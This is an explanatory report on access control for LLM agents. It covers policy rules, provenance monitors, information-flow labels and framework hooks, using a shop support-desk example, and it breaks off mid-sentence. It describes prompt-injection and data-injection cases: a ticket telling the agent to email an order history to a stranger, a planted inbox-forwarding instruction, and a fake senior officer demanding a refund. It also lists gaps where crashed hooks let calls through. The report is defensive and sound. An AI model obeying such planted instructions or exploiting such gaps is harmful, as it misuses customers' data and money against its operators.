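# Enforcing permissions and access limits for LLM agents in third-party applications

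## What is an agent permission, and when is it enforced?

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. A tool is a software function that a developer has described to the model, such as one that looks up a customer or issues a refund. Because these functions access systems outside the conversation, whoever runs the agent needs a way to limit which of them it uses, on whose data and for how much money. Computer security researchers have worked on this problem, known as access control, since the time-sharing machines of the 1960s.

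A shop might use an agent to handle customer support tickets. When a customer opens a ticket, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and tries to resolve the problem. The shop allows the agent to read only that customer's record, email only that customer, and refund up to $500. The shop stores the customer records itself, but it sends email through an outside mail service and issues refunds through an outside payment service.

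"Third party" has two meanings in this field, and both apply to the shop example. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), third parties are the tools and servers that an agent calls, which here are the mail and payment services. For a company that writes access controls for agents, the third party is the shop, which builds and runs its own application with the company's controls inside it. The distinction matters because the shop can rewrite its own code but cannot change what the payment service checks. This report uses "third-party application" for software like the shop's and "external service" for services like mail and payment.

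### From a goal to an effect

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to carry out an action such as issuing a refund. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own". Instead, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount of $120. The agent framework, also called a harness, is the software that reads this request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

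OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs code with the call's arguments; it sends the output back; and the model returns either an answer or another tool call. On the support desk, for example, a ticket about a broken kettle might result in calls to fetch the customer's record, then issue a refund, then send an email. To issue the refund, the framework sends the payment service a network request with the shop's key. The payment service checks the key and moves the money.

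So at least two pieces of ordinary code can each block the model's proposed action before it affects the customer's bank account. An enforcement point is a place in the software that can stop an action before it takes effect.

Anthropic runs its web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and the application normally sees the request and the result together, after the operation has run. The shop can leave such a tool switched off, but once it is on, the shop's code cannot intervene between the request and its effect. Coverage is how many of the routes to an effect pass through an enforcement point, and gaps like this one reduce it.

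### Permission, grant, approval, credential

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes several ideas that people call "access" in everyday speech.

A permission is a rule that allows a specific operation on a specific resource under stated conditions. For example, a permission might let an agent refund the order in the open ticket if the amount is at most $500. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task. The shop's support manager can read every record and refund any amount, but she gives the agent only a small part of that authority for each ticket. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. If the order is for a $700 espresso machine, a supervisor can approve the larger refund without changing the rule for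 the next ticket. A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof that a request comes from someone entitled to make it.

None of these is the same as having a tool. When the shop's developer adds the refund function to the model's list of tools, the model can request any refund the function's parameters allow, including $5,000 to a stranger. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) found that agents by default acted as a single party with full access to all their tools and data, and could call any tool at any time.

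A valid credential doesn't guarantee that a request is within the agent's permission either. The payment company Stripe lets account holders create restricted keys, and its *Restricted API keys* recommends them for AI agents in place of the ordinary secret key, which can do anything in the account. For each type of resource, the holder picks None, Read or Write. This is an improvement, since the shop can let its agent write refunds but give it no access to payouts. But these settings can't limit the agent to one customer or to refunds of up to $500, so the key's permissions would also allow a $5,000 refund.

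Zhou and Zhang describe the same loss with email. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential for the mail service that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential without error and would deliver to Bob just as readily. Every component has done its job and the restriction has still disappeared. Their condition for avoiding this is a simple inclusion. Let $P$ be the set of effects that the approved policy permits, and $E$ the set of effects that the credentials and checks, taken together, let through. Then

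$$E \subseteq P.$$

$E$ may be smaller than $P$, in which case the agent loses some useful work. If it is larger, somebody can get an effect that nobody authorised. (Their full version adds a mapping from concrete operations to the terms of the policy, because a service and a policy rarely describe an action in the same words.)

Approvals can enforce some limits that the credential does not. Stripe's *API keys* describes keys that an account holder tags as belonging to an autonomous agent. These keys have the same permissions as other restricted keys, but default rules require a human to review refunds, payouts and other sensitive actions. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a rule can also apply only to refunds above a chosen amount. The shop could therefore set its $500 limit in the payment service, but a person would decide on larger refunds, which the shop's own policy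 forbids.

### The same limit as an instruction, a log entry and a block

The shop's developer could write in the prompt that the agent must never refund more than $500, but nothing would then check whether the model complies. A control outside the model can compare each tool call with the policy. In observe mode, the control records that a $700 refund breaks the policy but lets it through. In enforce mode, it makes the same comparison and stops the call before it reaches the payment service.

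Commercial products already offer this switch. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets a developer set each policy on its agent gateway to active or log-only. The gateway evaluates both kinds but enforces only the active ones, so a shop could block oversized refunds while only logging misdirected email. One example in the AWS documentation is also a refund agent with a $500 limit. Its rule requires an amount of less than 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500, which the shop's "up to" allows.

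The benchmark *Mind the GAP* (2026) has an observe mode and an enforce mode. In observe mode, the prompt, tool descriptions and tool responses are the same as in a run with no control, so the log records what the model attempts without influencing it. In enforce mode, the model learns of the control only when a call is denied. The control also strips personal data from what the tools return in this mode.

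*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how much weaker an instruction is than a block, using 200 tasks written to tempt an agent into using a tool from outside its area. The agents reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Without any instruction, the three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. Uppala then gave each model a prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others.

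| Model | No instruction | Explicit list in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Messages whose sender falsely claimed a senior role worked best. With no instruction in place, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an analytics agent, picked the refund tool when someone posing as the chief financial officer demanded an urgent $5,000 refund.

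These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. All three models are small and, by late 2026, old; every task was designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool; and the set-up forced them to choose some tool, so they could not decline. When Uppala let the models decline and gave them requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases with only the prompt to restrict it, but Llama did so in only 13%. The zeros in the last column would hold for any model, because a proxy between the agent and the tools removed the forbidden ones from the list before the model saw it, and checked each call again before passing it on. The shop's agent needs the refund tool, so the shop cannot enforce its refund ceiling by hiding that tool and has to check the amount in each call instead.

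Even with these caveats, a check in code differs in kind from a model's judgement. Code that compares two numbers gives the same result however persuasive the ticket is. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, which leaves an attacker the other 1% to target. A better model would miss fewer requests, but the shop still couldn't know in advance which ones.

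Developers nonetheless leave many constraints to the prompt. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model, and graded each constraint by how firmly the program enforces it. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint cannot fail, because the model lacks the means to break it. The programs enforced 78% of all constraints in code, but 67% of those that shape the request to the model were prompt-only. Many of these concern output format and the like, so the figure does not measure permissions alone. Some gaps were dangerous. One coding agent, CodeWhale, ran a model's reply as a program whenever the reply contained a marked block of code, without checking for approval. Of 60 security-relevant weaknesses,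 the team triggered 38 in running software, and a small code fix stopped all 38.

The capability-bound option is often easy to implement. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the program already knows. If the program already has the order number, for example, the code should supply it and the refund function should not take it as a parameter. A support agent with this function cannot use it to specify another customer's order.

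### Two principles from 1975

The standard vocabulary for this comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They picture a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks who may enter. In one of their examples, a human airline reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but may not print the passenger list. The shop's rule about the open ticket is much like this one.

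Two of their design principles matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage. Complete mediation requires that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This also applies to saved results of earlier checks. If the shop's software stores the result "this agent may read customer 4417" and the ticket then closes, the software must delete that result.

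A related principle from Saltzer and Schroeder is to deny access unless a rule grants it, including in cases nobody thought of. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something useful, and someone soon complains, whereas one in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through that normal use may never reveal.

They also considered recording a breach instead of preventing it, and compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but the owner will see the damage. They thought this approach rarely suited computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the record. How useful a log is to the shop depends on the action. The shop may recover a mistaken refund once somebody reads the log, but it cannot recall an order history already emailed to a stranger.

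### Why agents strain both

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what access a job requires. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app's developer knows this, because the app does a fixed set of things and its code can be inspected. An agent has only a task described in ordinary language, and the task can change partway through. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The minimal policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change after the agent has already read text from strangers. Wiping the agent's memory and starting again is secure but loses useful context.

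A task also doesn't have one fixed set of requirements. To judge whether the kettle is faulty, the support agent might read other customers' complaints or look up the maker's fault notice. Only the first plan needs access to other people's records, so the task itself doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want least privilege to apply to the choice of plan as well: if $G$ is the set of granted permissions and $A(\pi)$ the set that a plan $\pi$ needs, the agent should look for an adequate plan with $A(\pi) \subseteq G$ before it asks for more. The shop still has to define $G$ before it knows what the agent will find, and $G$ has to allow enough access to investigate but little more.

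A different problem for complete mediation is that text with no authority can steer an agent that has a lot of authority. Everything in the model's context can affect its next action, and Kim and colleagues divide the resulting attacks into two types. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction, such as a line in a web page that tells the agent to delete the user's files. In a data injection, the attacker plants only misleading information, which the agent acts on while trying to help the user. For example, a user asks the agent to install a program, and the agent finds a fake installation guide and runs the attacker's script because the guide lists that as a step.

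On the support desk, if a ticket contains an instruction to send the order history to some other address, sending it would violate the email rule, and a control in enforce mode blocks it. If a customer falsely reports a broken kettle and asks for $480, the request passes every check because it involves the right customer and the amount is under the ceiling. Mediation establishes that the agent had authority for the action, but not whether it had a good reason to take it.

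The shop's agent has to read tickets to do its job, so the shop can't just have it disregard what it reads. Zhou and Zhang suggest asking what each source is entitled to decide. For example, a trusted directory may supply the address of a recipient whom the grant already allows. An instruction in a retrieved document to send Bob a copy would widen the grant, which the document isn't authorized to do.

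Even checking every call can miss a limit that applies across several calls. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Similarly, a support agent could issue two $300 refunds on the same ticket. The shop has to decide whether its $500 ceiling applies to each refund or to the whole ticket. If it applies to the ticket, the control needs a record of what the agent has already refunded.

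## How does a program decide whether an action is allowed?

A program that checks a tool call can use only the information that reaches it. To limit the size of each refund, it needs only the amount in the call, but to limit the total refunded on a ticket, it also needs the ticket's refund history. To make sure that only the customer receives her order history, it needs to know where the text of an email came from. Researchers have built all of these kinds of checks. Checks that take more into account depend more on someone having described the tools and data correctly.

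### Rules about one call

AWS's agent gateway decides whether to allow a tool call using rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. Each rule permits or forbids calls based on who is acting, which tool they are calling and on what resource. A rule can also add conditions on the call's arguments or the user's login token. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway allows a call if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise.

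The shop could write its refund ceiling, together with a 90-day limit on returns, as follows (with shortened names):

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.orderAgeDays > 90 };
```

Suppose the agent requests a $120 refund for a kettle bought 20 days ago. The forbid rule does not match, because 20 is not more than 90. The permit rule matches, because 120 is at most 500, so the gateway forwards the call. If the agent requests $700 for an espresso machine also bought 20 days ago, neither rule matches and the gateway denies the call by default. A $120 refund for a kettle bought 100 days ago matches both rules, and the gateway denies the call because the forbid rule overrides the permit rule.

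A forbid rule overrides any permit rule, regardless of their order. A permit rule can't limit what other rules permit, so the one above doesn't cap refunds at $500. If a colleague later adds a rule that permits refunds of up to $1,000 for loyal customers, an $800 refund to a loyal customer will go through. A rule that forbids refunds above $500 would block it.

The model fills in both the refund amount and the age of the order, but the shop can also rely more on the amount. The payment service pays whatever amount the model writes, so the check applies to the amount actually paid, even if the model gets it wrong. A wrong age changes only whether the check allows the refund, unless the refund tool looks up the order itself. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* similarly distinguishes values in the login token, which the model cannot alter,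 from values in the tool call, but its own 90-day rule takes the order date from the call.

Cedar has no loops or stored state, so evaluation is fast and the same request always gets the same answer. But Cedar rules also cannot add up refunds across requests, so two $300 refunds on one ticket each match the permit rule. The shop's own code could keep a running total and pass it to Cedar as another value, and Cedar would then only compare numbers.

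A fixed rule also has to suit every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent works. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of rules that allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments. Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then gets an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

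In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy restricts messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

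Here the policy has to grow after Alice's email and must not grow after the stranger's, yet both requests reach the agent as text returned by a tool. Progent doesn't try to tell them apart by reading them. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that a policy $P$ allows. A proposed policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

and an expansion if it is not. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, tests this for all possible arguments at once. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. If the stranger's email misleads the model that writes the rules, the model may propose allowing the forwarded inbox, but that proposal is an expansion and has no effect until someone approves it.

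Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with prompt injections in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

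In these runs, however, Progent automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdict blocked nothing. The results therefore mostly measure how well GPT-4o writes rules. Its first policy, without updates, already cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Human review brought that rate to zero, assuming an alert reviewer who would never allow money transfers to arbitrary recipients. Review need not take much time, because only 6% of updates were expansions.

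GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist more attacks even without Progent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, since a call that books the wrong hotel is as legitimate as one that books the right one. Progent can't block the false claim about a broken kettle for the same reason.

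The shop would want a refund ceiling that no model can change. Progent supports this with fixed rules, which it evaluates before the generated ones. As with Cedar, the ceiling has to be a forbid rule. If it is instead written as a rule that allows refunds of up to $500, a $700 refund matches no fixed rule and passes to the generated policy, which might allow it. Limiting the total refunded on a ticket is harder. After a $300 refund, the model could propose lowering the ceiling to $200, but it isn't required to.

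### Rules about earlier events

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that keeps the history itself. It records each message, tool call and result as an event, and links the event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Developers write the policy in Datalog, a database query language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. In this style, the shop could forbid a second refund on a ticket with one line:

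```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, t), PaidRefund(e, t).
```

This means FORGE should deny action `a` if it is a refund on ticket `t` and a recorded event `e` is a refund already paid on `t`. The rule is stricter than a $500 limit on total refunds, since it would also block a second refund of $10.

Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of events of any length. In FORGE's main example, an event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. A similar pair of rules marks events that depend on sensitive data. A final rule denies any email to an outsider that is both tainted and sensitive. An agent can therefore still send email after reading either a stranger's document or a confidential file, but after reading both it can't email anyone outside the company.

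This rule would be useless on the support desk without changes. Every ticket is untrusted input and every order history is sensitive, so the rule would also stop the agent from emailing the customer. The shop would have to add an exception for the address in that customer's record.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and that the recorded events and links are accurate. Unnecessary links make FORGE block too much, but a missing link can hide an attacker's influence, so FORGE treats each model reply as dependent on everything in the history that the model received.

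A record of calls can also differ from what happened in the external service. Suppose the payment service pays a refund but its reply times out. No `PaidRefund` event is recorded, so the rule lets the agent try again, and the customer gets the money twice. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the retry the same identifier as the original request, so that a service that supports this can recognise the duplicate. For limits that several agents share, they want the software to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents can both see the same allowance as available and both spend it.

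The published test closest to the shop's situation is FORGE's run on τ²-Bench. The benchmark simulates airline and retail customer service under long written policies about refunds, cancellations and payments. Palumbo and colleagues translated those policies into Datalog and ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with and without enforcement, with the written policy in the prompt both times. Enforcement raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer.

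Blocking actions can help an agent finish its work, because the tasks require compliance with the policy and FORGE gives the agent the reason for a denial, so the agent can correct itself. The effect varied a lot by model. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The median decision took less than a millisecond, and tasks took at most 7% longer and cost at most 4% more. Overhead was higher in a multi-agent drug-safety system, at about 20%.

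### Copying a file and then uploading it

These rules work because a tool's name and arguments describe what it does. A shell tool, which runs any command the agent types, is harder to check because its single argument may contain an entire program. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to GitHub but must not upload the company's list of servers. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the server list, and then runs the same upload command again. A monitor should allow the first upload and block the second, although the two commands are identical.

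Tether, which the team built mainly at Google DeepMind, does this by storing a secrecy label for every file. Write $\sigma(x)$ for the label on file $x$. When an action copies a source $s$ to a destination $d$, Tether sets

$$\sigma(d) = \sigma(s)$$

After the copy, the report has the server list's label (leaving aside any label on the destination folder), so a rule that allows uploads only of public files blocks the second upload. The result is the same if the agent passes the data through ten temporary files first.

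If the agent has a typed copy tool, with one argument for the source and one for the destination, this label is exact because the call identifies the only file whose contents end up in the destination. The shop would still have to trust that the tool does nothing else.

With a shell, the monitor has to infer the copy from requests to the operating system. These reveal that a process opened certain files and then wrote to another, but not which bytes went where. If the process read files $s_1, \dots, s_n$ before writing to $d$, Tether sets

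$$\sigma(d) = \sigma(s_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \sigma(s_n),$$

where $\sqcup$ combines labels into one at least as restrictive as each of them. The files that really contributed to $d$ are some subset of those the process read. The label is therefore never too lax for activity that Tether can trace, but it can be too strict. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a text search over the whole disk. The search opens every file, secret ones included, even if it prints one harmless line. Tether has to assume that the agent has now read the secrets, and blocks what it tries next. If Tether ignored such reads, it would also miss a script that opens the same files in order to steal them.

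A command may take effect before anyone can observe what it does. Tether avoids this by running each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holding its network requests at a proxy. It keeps the file changes and releases the requests only if the policy allows them.

The team replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). They compared this with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a model judges each command. Using Claude Sonnet 5, Auto Mode stopped 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the team gave it Tether's policy to read, those rates fell to 89.2% and 3.5%.

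Tether's scope excludes databases and background processes, which it does not model but can block outright. It also can't recognise harm in the content of a permitted change, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is supposed to edit. By the team's count, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena required judging content.

The 4.7% is probably optimistic for a new application, because the team revised the policy against benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. Replaying old runs also can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a block and finished its task. Sistla and colleagues say their tracing method slowed the experiments considerably, but do not say by how much.

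### Limits that follow the data

Tether's labels are an example of information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries restrictions and anything derived from it inherits them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this idea to a whole agent in a system from Microsoft called Fides. Each item gets two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with the item. The confidentiality label can be a set of people who may read it. When the agent combines items, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the whole:

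$$\text{readers}(x \text{ with } y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

The model's context, meaning all the text it has received so far, has labels too.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to Fides, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe two rules that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the context and the arguments that matter are trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An action with serious consequences, such as a refund, must satisfy the trusted-action rule, while a tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two.

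Suppose a customer, Ana, opens a ticket with a shop's support desk. Anyone can write anything in a ticket, so the shop labels its text untrusted and lists Ana and the shop's staff as allowed readers. Her customer number comes from the shop's login system, so it is trusted. The agent uses the number to fetch her record, which contains her email address and order history. The database tool labels both as trusted and readable by Ana and the staff.

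The agent then writes a reply to Ana containing the order history. If the model has not read the ticket text, its context is still trusted and the trusted-action rule allows the email. If it has read the text, its context is untrusted and that rule fails, so Fides applies the permitted-flow rule. This rule allows the email because Ana is among the permitted readers.

Now suppose the ticket includes an instruction to send the history to mallory@example.com, and the model follows it. The context is untrusted and Mallory is not a permitted reader, so the email breaks both rules. Fides blocks it even if no part of the system recognises the instruction as an attack.

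Refunds are less convenient because, once the model has read the ticket, the trusted-action rule blocks every refund unless a person approves it. The ticket contains a stranger's text, which may have influenced the model's decision. Keeping the agent from reading tickets would avoid the approvals, but then it couldn't do much customer support.

Fides and an earlier design, CaMeL, restore some of this freedom by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The software stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or to a second model, which can read the contents but has no tools. In CaMeL, a custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks the policy at every tool call. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the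 tools return, whereas a Fides agent may open a variable, which makes its context untrusted.

Fides can also force the second model to answer in a fixed format. The shop might have it classify each complaint as a faulty item, a late delivery or a wrong item, and let the planning model treat that answer as trusted. An attacker who controls the ticket could still choose the category, but could not insert an address or an amount. Zhou and Zhang warn against relying on the format alone. A yes-or-no answer about whether a draft is approved for release contains hardly any information, yet it can determine whether confidential data leaves the company.

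#### Deliberate exceptions

Sometimes the shop wants to relax a label. If Ana's kettle needs replacing, the courier needs her street address, but the label on the address doesn't allow the courier to read it. Releasing restricted data on purpose is called declassification. The shop might allow it only for name and street address, only to this courier, and only after someone has approved a replacement. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, which lets untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

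Endorsement can spare the user many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email with ten to-do items, each of which needs a tool with serious consequences. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls, but if the user endorses the email first, the agent can make them without asking again. The user should read the email carefully before endorsing it, because any instruction hidden in it also becomes trusted. Their agent, Prudentia, has no equivalent for declassification. They thought that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so the user approves each such call separately.

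Unless the program allows exceptions, labels tend to become more restrictive as the agent works. Anything in a language model's context can affect its output, so by default the output inherits the restrictions on everything the model has read. If the agent handles tickets from Ana and Ben in one conversation, only the shop's staff may read what it writes next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and suggests, as one remedy, estimating how much information each output carries about each input. That would be less restrictive, but access would then depend on an estimate instead of a definite rule.

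#### What the labels cost

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 than a basic planner under policy enforcement. With the policy checks switched off, hiding and revealing data reduced task completion by 6.3%. These results are from 2025, and both models are now old.

Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with an unprotected agent. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because real products without such defences require a person to approve risky calls, and benchmarks do not count those interruptions. They instead measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals. With no approvals allowed, Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the labels and rules, completed up to 9% more tasks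 than Fides. It also reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Palumbo and colleagues ran Fides's label rules inside FORGE and compared them with their own provenance rules. The provenance rules evaluate each action separately, based on whether the user requested its effect and whether the recipient or other target came from an acceptable source. An action can therefore go ahead even if there is untrusted text elsewhere in the context. All four agents below used GPT-4o and received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

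| Additional control | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Model selects the tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Fides's label rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

This test shows how little an agent can do under strict labels when it reads everything directly. It did not test Fides as a whole, since the agent did not use the Fides planner, which hides untrusted data. The provenance rules preserved nearly twice as much work with similar security, but still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The mean run took 5.9 seconds with no additional control, 7.7 with provenance rules and 10.2 with label rules. The median increase for provenance rules was only about 6%, so a minority of runs must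 have slowed down a lot.

AgentDojo may no longer be hard enough to measure what policies add. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a new system, ELBA, on the benchmark's Slack tasks and found that every model resisted all 105 attacks under both designs, even with the policies switched off. The separation between planning and untrusted data may explain this, or the models themselves may have resisted these particular attacks. A year earlier, however, Costa and colleagues found that without policy checks, every planner they tested, including Fides, let some practical attacks through.

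### Who writes the rules

All these systems establish that an agent stays within its policy, but none can establish that the policy is what the shop wants. Writing a good policy by hand takes a long time. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux. Several teams therefore have a language model draft the policy and use other software to check it for mistakes.

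AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in ordinary language, which a model translates into Cedar. The software first checks that the tools and arguments in the draft exist. A solver then looks for rules that can never match, that always match or that cancel each other out. For example, it catches a rule that requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member when the author meant either one.

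The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In one AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The software reports that the new version is more permissive, but a person still has to decide whether that was intended.

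These checks would not catch a ceiling of $5,000 where the shop meant $500, because the rule is consistent and matches some requests but not others. The gateway would enforce it exactly as written. The checks would also miss the error in AWS's own refund rule, which rejects a refund of exactly $500 although the stated requirement allows it.

FORGE can also have a model translate a written policy into rules, though Palumbo and colleagues say the translation has no formal guarantee. They check that every written requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement behind it. This would catch a missing ceiling, and it might catch one with an extra zero if the person comparing the rule with the requirement notices the error.

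A program can catch a wrong number in a policy only if someone has separately stated the right one. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026), a model drafts rules from tool specifications, harmless runs and cases where known attacks were not stopped. A solver then searches for any case in which the draft policy breaks a security requirement fixed in advance. If it finds one, the draft goes back for revision. Once no such case remains, an administrator reviews the rules before they take effect. If the requirements included "no refund above $500", the solver would catch a draft rule that allowed refunds up to $5,000.

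The requirements a policy must satisfy can be much shorter than the policy itself. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules with many exceptions, and the team proved that it satisfies seven general requirements, using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One requirement is that secret data never leaves the local machine. A shop manager could judge that requirement far more easily than she could review the 24 rules.

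A correct policy can still produce wrong decisions if its inputs are wrong. ActGov uses a model at run time to fill in some of the facts its rules need, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The decision follows mechanically from those facts, but an attacker who misleads the model about the source can still change the outcome.

Labels have a similar weakness. The shop's database tool labelled Ana's email address as trusted because it came from the shop's own records. If customers can edit their contact details online, someone who breaks into Ana's account can change the address before opening a ticket. The agent then sends her order history to the thief, and both of Fides's rules allow it.

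The policy also relies on an accurate account of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang consider a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. A rule that checks only the name and arguments would not detect the change. They propose that each tool come with an explicit list of the resources it may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data and what it may change. The control may miss an effect that the list leaves out, and it may block useful work if the list includes effects the tool cannot have. The shop can check such a list against the code of its own tools, but for the mail and payment services it has to rely on the provider's description.

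## Which controls do agent frameworks give developers?

Systems such as FORGE and Fides are research software, so a developer building the shop's agent today would more likely start with the controls in an agent framework. Most of these controls are places where the developer can run their own check. A check that runs before a tool call can block it, while one that runs afterwards can only record what happened or change what the model sees. Some frameworks let the call through if the check crashes or hangs, so the developer also needs to know how their framework handles these failures.

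### Checks before the call

The simplest control is to hide a tool from the model, as Uppala's proxy did. In the Claude Agent SDK, which lets developers build on the software behind the coding agent Claude Code, a developer can hide a built-in tool by adding its name to a list of disallowed tools. The SDK also has a list of allowed tools, which approves those tools in advance but doesn't restrict the agent to them. Anthropic warns that if a developer puts only the file-reading tool on this list and turns on the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files.

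The shop can't hide the refund tool, so it needs a hook, which is a function that the developer writes and the framework runs at a set point. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 such points in Claude Code. The most useful one for permissions comes just before each tool call. A hook at that point receives the tool's name and arguments, and can deny the call, change the arguments or request approval. The shop's hook would deny any refund above $500 and return the reason to the model. If several hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides the others.

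If this hook crashes, the SDK by default ignores the error and passes the call to the remaining permission checks. If those checks allow refunds, a $700 refund goes out. If the hook exceeds its time limit, ten minutes by default, the SDK blocks the call. Recent versions have an option to block the call after a crash too. According to Anthropic, the option has no effect if the hook catches its own error and returns an empty result, because the SDK treats an empty result as no objection to the call.

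Claude Code can also run a shell script as a hook. The script blocks a call by exiting with code 2, but other error codes don't block it. Many programs exit with code 1 when something goes wrong, so a script with an ordinary bug may fail to block the call.

A working check can also be in the wrong place. The Claude Agent SDK considers each call in six steps:

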